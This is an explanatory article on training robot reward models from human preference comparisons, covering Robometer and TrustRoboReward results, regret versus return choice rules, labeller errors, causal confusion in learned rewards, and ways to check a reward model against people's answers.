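The program reduces every video to eight frames so that the model can't rely on video length to tell the answer. It also draws half of the different-task pairs from a single data source, so that the model often can't rely on the background either. When Liang and colleagues left out each of the three methods in turn, the model's ability to rank attempts dropped most without rewinding.

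Two losses do most of the training. The preference loss for a pair is −ln P(the better video). The other loss applies to single videos in which the program can calculate the robot's progress:

progress loss = −average over frames of Σ (target for bin i) × ln(prediction for bin i).

The researchers divide progress, which runs from 0 to 1, into ten bins. In a successful video of eight frames, the target is 1/8 at the first frame, 4/8 at the fourth and 1 at the last. The program splits each target between the two nearest bins. In a rewound video the targets fall as the video runs backwards, and in a video of the wrong task they stay at 0. A video of an ordinary failure has no progress targets, because nobody has recorded how far the robot got at each moment, but it can still serve as the worse video in a comparison. A third loss trains the model to detect when the robot has succeeded. Training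 minimises the sum of the three losses.

The preference loss resembles the Bradley-Terry loss, but Robometer takes both videos as input together and predicts which is better, without first giving each a reward. When Liang and colleagues tried separate rewards, rankings became much less accurate. A robot in training receives the progress score as its reward, so the comparisons affect that reward only indirectly, through the network that the progress and preference outputs share.

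This indirect effect was large. The researchers tested how well the progress scores ranked failed, mediocre and successful attempts at the same task, in places absent from the training data. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 if every pair is in the right order and −1 if every pair is reversed. Progress training alone gave 0.31. Adding comparisons raised τ to 0.54, and adding recordings of failures raised it to 0.64. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.64 would mean that 82% of pairs were in the right order.

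### How well the scores match human labels

For RoboReward's own benchmark, people rated each robot's progress from 1 to 5. The table gives each model's average distance from those ratings, as reported by Liang and colleagues.

| Model | Average error in points |
|---|---|
| RoboReward-8B | 0.67 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.69 |
| Robometer | 0.72 |
| Robometer, trained on RoboReward's data alone | 0.75 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.85 |
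| The four-billion-parameter base model, without reward training | 1.03 |

Robometer and RoboReward-4B start from base models of the same size, so the drop in error from 0.85 to 0.75 with the same training data is good evidence that Robometer's training method is better. Training Robometer on over 20 times as many trajectories lowered the error by only another 0.03. The extra data helped more on the ranking test, where τ rose from 0.55 to 0.64. RoboReward-8B, with twice as many parameters, has a lower error than Robometer on this benchmark but a lower τ of 0.47 on the ranking test. Liang and colleagues suggest that the benchmark favours larger models because it uses only five score levels and evaluates only the final frame.

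They also used both reward models to train a real arm to take a bowl from a dish rack and put it on the table. In about 45 minutes, Robometer's rewards raised the success rate from 20% to 85%, compared with 55% for RoboReward-4B. RoboReward often gave full marks when the arm picked up the wrong object, which ended the attempt early and rewarded the mistake. With 20 test attempts per policy, the 30-point gap has a standard error of about 14 points, so its true size is uncertain. In a second task, the arm had to put corn in a pot and then cover it with the lid. Success rose from 20% to 70% with Robometer and stayed at 20% with RoboReward.

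### When scores and choices disagree

A model that both scores and compares videos may contradict itself. It might give one video a 3 and another a 2, yet choose the second when comparing them directly. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) found such reversals in 20.15% of the pairs in its training data, which GPT-5-mini labeled. A reward model trained on both the scores and the comparisons would get contradictory labels for the same two videos.

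The researchers kept the choices and changed the scores, because choices agreed better with human judgements. Their method finds the smallest change to the scores that removes every reversal. Suppose four videos have scores of 2, 1, 5 and 3, and the choices rank the second video worst, followed by the fourth, the first and the third. In that order, the scores are 1, 3, 2 and 5. The 3 and the 2 are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, 2.5, rounded up to 3, which gives 1, 3, 3 and 5.

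Reversals in the training data fell to 0% because the method is designed to remove them, and a tie such as 3 and 3 does not count as a reversal even if the model chose one of the videos. Wang and colleagues also proved that, before rounding, the new scores are at least as close to the true ones as the old scores were, assuming the choices reflect the true order. GPT-5-mini's choices matched the human labels in only about 82% of test comparisons, so some of the changes probably made correct scores wrong.

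Training on the repaired data made the reward model more consistent on new videos. Its scores and choices agreed 71.9% of the time, compared with 64.8% for the same model trained on the unrepaired labels and 57.3% for RoboReward-4B. Its agreement with human judgments improved much less, from 77.1 to 78.0 on a combined accuracy measure out of 100.

The researchers also compared the models' judgements with detailed human ratings of 1,000 test examples. The correlation was 0.42 for the new model's scores and 0.55 for its choices, compared with 0.38 and 0.49 for RoboReward. They then tuned a video generator with each reward model, and three annotators compared the resulting videos of robot tasks. The new model's videos won about 69% of 68 comparisons. Because the test used generated video, it gives no direct evidence about a physical robot.

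### What people still decide

These systems still use human judgement, but in different places. People steered many of the robots in the recordings and described what the robots were doing. In one of Robometer's sources, evaluators scored how much of the task each robot had completed, and the program used those scores to form pairs. Liang and colleagues also spent about two minutes per source watching ten videos to mark when the task was finished, since operators often keep recording afterwards. For TrustRoboReward, experts relabelled the groups in which the choices were circular (A better than B, B better than C and C better than A), which made up fewer than 1% of all groups. People also labelled the test data in both projects.

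Nearly all of these judgements concern whether, or how far, a robot completed its task. Two successful carries, one low and one high, would form a different-outcome pair in Robometer's training only if an evaluator had given them different completion scores. The progress targets do not depend on speed either. A carry that takes five seconds and one that takes twenty both become eight frames, with the same targets from 1/8 to 1. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that the model also has no direct information about contact forces or the firmness of a grip. It may therefore give a full score to a robot that sets the mug down too hard.

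A written instruction can convey some of what a person wants. One of Robometer's training sources includes instructions such as stirring three times, and one test task was to move a computer mouse while avoiding another object. But a user would have to know her preference and put it into words beforehand. Progress labels are therefore a poor substitute for asking people how they want a task done. Torne and colleagues asked by letting annotators compare robots on hygiene and care as well as speed.

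The two approaches could work together. A general model could judge whether the mug reached the table, and a few comparisons or corrections from the user could teach it how she likes the mug carried. Liang and colleagues trained Robometer further on a collection of about 11,000 robot successes and failures, using only one graphics processor, and its τ on that collection rose from 0.44 to 0.79. But those data again concerned success and failure, and no one has tested whether 20 answers from one person could adapt the model to her taste in the same way.

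## Why a reward model can fit people's answers and still train poor behaviour

A reward model can predict people's answers well and still train a robot badly, whichever source the answers come from. Sometimes the engineer has assumed the wrong rule for how people choose, so the rewards that best explain the answers differ from the ones people have in mind. In other cases the model has learned to score something that merely accompanied good behaviour in the training data.

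### Reward collected or regret

The usual Bradley-Terry formula compares two segments by their return, the total reward collected during each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, proposed that people instead judge a segment by its regret, meaning how far it falls short of the best behaviour possible from the same start. When actions have predictable results,

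regret = best total from the start − (reward collected + best total from the end).

Suppose a wheeled robot loses one unit of reward for every step until it reaches a goal. In segment A, it starts ten steps away and takes three steps straight towards the goal. In segment B, it starts one step away but wanders and takes three steps to arrive.

| | Segment A | Segment B |
|---|---|---|
| Reward collected | −3 | −3 |
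| Best total from the start | −10 | −1 |
| Best total from the end | −7 | 0 |
| Regret | −10 − (−3 − 7) = 0 | −1 − (−3 + 0) = 2 |

Someone who judges by return has no reason to prefer either segment, but someone who judges by regret has an 88% chance of choosing A, or 1 / [1 + exp(−2)], according to the logistic curve with regret in place of return. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) includes another pair in which both segments have a return of −2 but one has a regret of 4, as it would if both its steps led away from the goal.

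A reward model that wrongly assumes people compared A and B by return, the total reward over all steps, can fit an 88% preference for A only by giving A's three steps 2 more units of reward in total than B's. It can do this by making places far from the goal more valuable than places near it, and a robot trained on that reward may stay away from the goal.

Knox and colleagues tested the two rules on 50 people recruited online, who first learned a delivery game by playing it. Most moves cost a small amount, reaching the destination earned $50, and hitting a sheep lost $50. The players then compared pairs of segments, which gave 1,812 usable answers. Because the players had been taught the reward, the researchers could check which rule better predicted their answers from it. The average loss was 0.62 for return and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the actual answer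 typically had a probability of 54% under return and 57% under regret, so the difference was small and neither rule predicted individual answers precisely.

The choice of rule mattered more when the researchers learned a reward from the answers. With about 18 to 90 answers, rewards learned under the regret rule produced near-perfect driving more often than those learned under the return rule. With about 180 or more, rewards learned under either rule did so every time. But the researchers had added a second batch of pairs to help the return rule. Without that batch, a van trained on the return rule's reward did worse than one moving at random.

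In some tasks, the return rule fails even with unlimited data. Suppose the engineer adds 2 to the reward for every step in the example, so that each step gives a reward of 1 instead of −1. Any two three-step segments both gain 6, so the model predicts the same answers as before. But the best behaviour has reversed, because the robot now gets more reward by never arriving. Knox and colleagues proved that the regret rule avoids this problem. With unlimited answers about every possible pair, it recovers a reward that has the same best behaviour as the true one. An engineer who assumes the return rule can avoid the reversal by making every episode the same length. Knox and colleagues suspect that researchers often fix episode length partly for this reason.

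Regret is harder to calculate because the program needs the highest total reward available from every position, which changes whenever the reward model changes. Knox and colleagues approximated this total with policies prepared in advance, on a grid of 100 squares. The regret rule also assumes that people recognise the best behaviour, which is doubtful for a robot arm with seven joints.

A simpler precaution is to show complete attempts from the same start. If actions have predictable results and both attempts run to the end, return and regret predict the same answer. The display study by de Heuvel and colleagues came close to this, since each pair of paths shared a start and a goal. However, whole attempts take longer to watch, and a single answer has to cover everything in them.

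### Labellers who prefer the lower score

In the user study for *Residual Reward Models*, volunteers compared segments of a simulated arm trying to open a window. In one kind of comparison, most preferred the segment with the lower return, even though the screen showed both returns.

Seeing the returns probably pulled the volunteers' answers towards the segment with the higher return. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed players of the delivery game each segment's return without telling them to use it. These players preferred the segment with the higher return 75.3% of the time, compared with 48.6% in a group that saw no numbers. Volunteers who chose the lower return despite seeing the returns therefore probably had a definite reason.

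There are two possible explanations for these choices. The programmed reward may leave out something people care about, such as smooth movement, which is the researchers' explanation. Or the volunteers may have accepted the reward but judged by regret. The formula for the window task rewards the arm at every step for having its hand near the handle and the window nearly open. An arm that starts close to success and then fumbles can therefore collect more reward than one that starts further away and moves directly. The study cannot distinguish between the two explanations, and it does not report how often volunteers chose the lower-return option overall.

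If the formula is incomplete, an engineer needs to learn a new reward from people. If people judge by regret, the formula may be fine, and the mistake is in how she interprets their answers.

### Teaching people to answer as the model assumes

An engineer can try to get people to answer by the rule instead of changing the rule to match people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues taught ten players to judge a path by its "score so far", or return. The players did 18 practice comparisons, 12 of them with feedback, and the researchers told them not to choose a path because it looked likely to score well later. Another ten learned to judge by the highest final score still possible, which ranked the paths in this game exactly as regret would. In other experiments, the researchers displayed the return or the regret, taught the rule in one game and tested it in another, or only reworded the question.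 The table shows how many answers agreed with each rule.

| What the researchers changed | Return: control group | Return: after the change | Regret: control group | Regret: after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the quantity | 48.6% | 75.3% | 55.9% | 75.8% |
| Taught the rule | 53.7% | 75.5% | 68.8% | 75.4% |
| Taught the rule, then changed the game | 60.0% | 86.3% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
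| Reworded the question | 54.8% | 65.2% | 69.9% | 68.7% |

In all four control groups, regret matched more answers than return did, by 7 to 15 points. Teaching people the return rule therefore moved them away from how they would otherwise have answered, and many of them noticed. When asked how often they agreed that the path with the higher score so far was better, from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed), they gave an average of 4.2. People who had learned the regret rule gave that rule 6.3.

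Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that such training changes only how a person turns her reward into answers, not the reward itself. This defence is fair if she can apply the rule to her own reward. Everyone in these experiments had learned the reward in numbers, so they could apply the rule by doing arithmetic. Someone judging how a robot should carry her mug has no such numbers. If she follows the rule and picks the segment she likes less, her answer is a calculation done at the engineer's request and no longer her preference. Such answers may still help to measure her reward indirectly, but the engineer would have to check the result against choices she makes freely.

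A closer fit to people's answers did not guarantee a better reward. Teaching people the return rule raised its agreement with their answers by 22 points, but rewards learned from those answers produced near-perfect driving less often than rewards learned from the control group's. The researchers attribute this to the return rule's inability to determine the reward. After the game changed, the same teaching improved the learned reward. With only ten people in each group, it is hard to say which result is more typical.

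Rewording the question is the mildest of these changes, because people still decide what a good answer is. Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers towards return, while asking which reflected "better decision-making" had no clear effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make people consider where each path ended. The wording significantly increased agreement with a different rule from the one they intended. An engineer should therefore test a new question on a few people before building a data set with it.

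### Errors that the formula does not expect

Under the Bradley-Terry model, people make mistakes mainly when the two options have similar rewards, but careless people also get easy comparisons wrong. *Residual Reward Models* compared the two kinds of error using simulated labellers, on a task in which a robot arm presses a button.

| Labeller | Standard method | Method that starts from a rough hand-written reward |
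|---|---|---|
| Follows the Bradley-Terry model | 72% | 99% |
| Wrong on 10% of pairs, easy or hard | 16% | 99% |
| Wrong on 15% of pairs, easy or hard | 2% | 46% |

The figures are the robots' success rates. The first row comes from a test that used a different standard method and shorter training, so only the other two rows are directly comparable. In those rows, success drops steeply with a small increase in careless answers. Real labellers may well make more errors than this, since the display study could not rule out an error rate of 19%.

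The second method keeps an engineer's rough formula, such as the distance from the hand to the button, and uses people's answers only to learn a correction to it. It was almost unaffected when 10% of the answers were careless. It suits tasks where someone can write down roughly what success looks like. It offers less protection for personal preferences, such as how high to carry a mug, because the formula contains no information about the user and the correction has to supply all of it.

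### Learning the wrong cause

The second failure can occur even when every answer is correct and the choice rule is right. In the feeding task studied by Tien and colleagues, the reward model was accurate, but the robot trained with it performed poorly. The model had learned to use the signed distance between the spoon and the mouth. In a simplified version, let d be the spoon's distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values for positions behind it. The true reward is −|d|, and the learned one is −d.

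| Spoon | True reward | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 cm in front of the mouth | −20 | −20 |
| At the mouth | 0 | 0 |
| 20 cm behind the mouth | −20 | +20 |

In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached from the front, where the two formulas rank every pair identically. Held-out answers about the same recordings cannot show the difference between the formulas, however many there are. But a robot that maximises the learned reward moves the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

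Researchers call this causal confusion, because the model rewards a feature that accompanies good behaviour as if it caused that behaviour. Tien and colleagues also trained a two-jointed robot arm to reach a target. Fast joint movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data, and the trained arm folded up and spun. Its reward model predicted 96.6% of held-out comparisons correctly, but the arm succeeded in 10% of attempts, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward.

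More data helped in one task and hardly at all in another.

| Training comparisons | Feeding: held-out accuracy | Feeding: robot success | Scratching: held-out accuracy | Scratching: robot success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 780 | 89.1% | 5.7% | 86.9% | 0% |
| 7,140 | 96.0% | 43.7% | 91.8% | 0.3% |
| 52,326 | 97.6% | 60.3% | 92.8% | 1.3% |

An engineer also can't choose a reward model by accuracy alone. When Tien and colleagues added errors to the simulated answers, a model with 99.5% accuracy on its validation pairs trained a worse robot than one with 98.5%.

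They also tried several remedies. Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching arm's performance but did not help the feeding robot, whose problem came from an input that the reward needs. The scratching robot improved a great deal once the reward model received a signal that directly indicated whether a scratch had occurred. Both remedies require the engineer to know in advance what matters. Penalising the robot for straying from the behaviour in the training data does not require this knowledge, but it made performance worse.

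A robot can also confuse causes even when its reward is correct. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of a video game in which the coin is always on the right, so a program learns to run right instead of looking for the coin. An engineer with a badly behaved robot should therefore check whether the learned reward scores the bad behaviour above known good behaviour. If it does, the reward is at fault, as in Tien and colleagues' three tasks.

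### Asking people for their reasons

People may be able to explain their choices, which the choices alone do not do. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) attaches a short reason to each choice. In the main test, a simulated arm had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was always red in the training data for picking up and always blue in the data for placing. The researchers then swapped the colours.

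Their method uses a language model to turn the reason, "the cube is larger", into a list of numbers that defines a direction. A second network turns each trajectory into a list of the same length. The program splits this list into a part that lies along the reason's direction and a remainder, which splits the reward in the same way:

reward = reason part + remainder.

Training applies the Bradley-Terry loss to the reason part alone and adds

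penalty = (remainder of A − remainder of B)².

Suppose the network adds 1 unit to the remainder when a clip shows a red cube. Every comparison of a red cube with a blue one then has a penalty of 1, so training shrinks the bonus. Another term limits the reason part's share of the reward so that the remainder does not disappear.

These formulas would not be enough if every large cube were red, because the network could encode redness along the "larger" direction. The method also needs the same reason to occur with different colours, which the two tasks provided. The next table gives the share of pairs each reward model ranked correctly after training on 1,000 comparisons per task.

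| Training data | Picking, original colours | Picking, swapped colours | Placing, swapped colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices from one task | 98% | 54% | 83% |
| Choices from both tasks | 95% | 60% | 82% |
| Choices and reasons from both tasks | 99% | 82% | 94% |

All three models look nearly perfect with the original colours, but swapping the colours shows that the first two had relied heavily on colour to judge the picking task. The effect was larger when the models worked from camera images, where accuracy on the swapped picking task was 17% without reasons, far below chance, and 71% with reasons.

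How the program uses the reasons matters too. A simpler method, which also trained the model to score how well each clip fitted the reason but left out the split, reached only 62% on the swapped picking task. With the split, accuracy was still 78% when only a quarter of the comparisons came with reasons. This makes the method more practical, since an engineer could ask "why?" after every fourth answer.

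Hwang and colleagues also tested whether the learned reward carried over to a task that had no comparisons of its own. Accuracy rose from 55% to 66%, but about a third of the pairs were still wrong. Robots trained on these rewards succeeded up to twice as often as those trained by the other methods.

A program supplied all the choices and reasons, and in the cube tasks the stated reason was always the true one. People are less reliable, and someone may choose a clip because the arm grips gently but give the cube's size as the reason because it is easier to put into words. The penalty would then train the reward model to ignore the gentle grip, which was the real reason. The best evidence from people is the driving study by Basu and colleagues, whose results favoured asking for reasons, but participants picked them from a short list of features. Nobody has yet tested this method with reasons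 in people's own words.

### Matching the check to the failure

Asking people some of the questions twice helps to detect a wrong choice rule. Suppose they give the same answer both times in 82% of cases, and their errors are independent and equally common on every pair. They are then right 90% of the time, so a perfect reward model would predict 90% of their answers. A model that predicts only 70% is missing something systematic, and a wrong choice rule or a missing feature could explain the gap. If people repeat their answer only 58% of the time, even a perfect model would predict only 70%, and the engineer needs clearer questions more than a new rule.

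Retest agreement measures whether people give the same answer when asked again. It cannot detect causal confusion, in which the reward model learns to reward the wrong feature. A person who always picks the larger cube has perfect retest agreement even if the model learns to reward the cube's colour instead of its size. Retest agreement also cannot show that answers reflect preferences, because someone trained to add up scores will probably get the same total twice.

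To find a wrong cause, the engineer has to ask people about behaviour that the training data did not contain, which the newly trained robot produces. She can show clips of this behaviour beside earlier good attempts, ask people which they prefer, and compare their answers with the reward model's predictions. In the feeding example, the model would confidently favour the spoon behind the head and people would reject it. Twenty such pairs are enough to expose a large failure, since a model that is 90% accurate would get 14 or fewer right only about 1% of the time. Judging them takes less than two minutes if the clips are as short as those of Christiano and colleagues. The engineer can add the answers to the training data, but she has to repeat the check after each round because the retrained robot may exploit another weakness in the reward model.

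Both checks can succeed with labellers who are not the robot's users. A paid rater may consistently approve a feeding motion that someone with a stiff neck finds uncomfortable, and a labeller trained to follow a rule may approve a robot she would not want at home. Only a trial with the people the robot will serve can reveal these problems. The trial should also vary whatever stayed the same in the training data, such as the cup, the lighting and the side from which the robot approaches. If the trial uses only the red cup from the training clips, a robot that has learned to look for red will pass.
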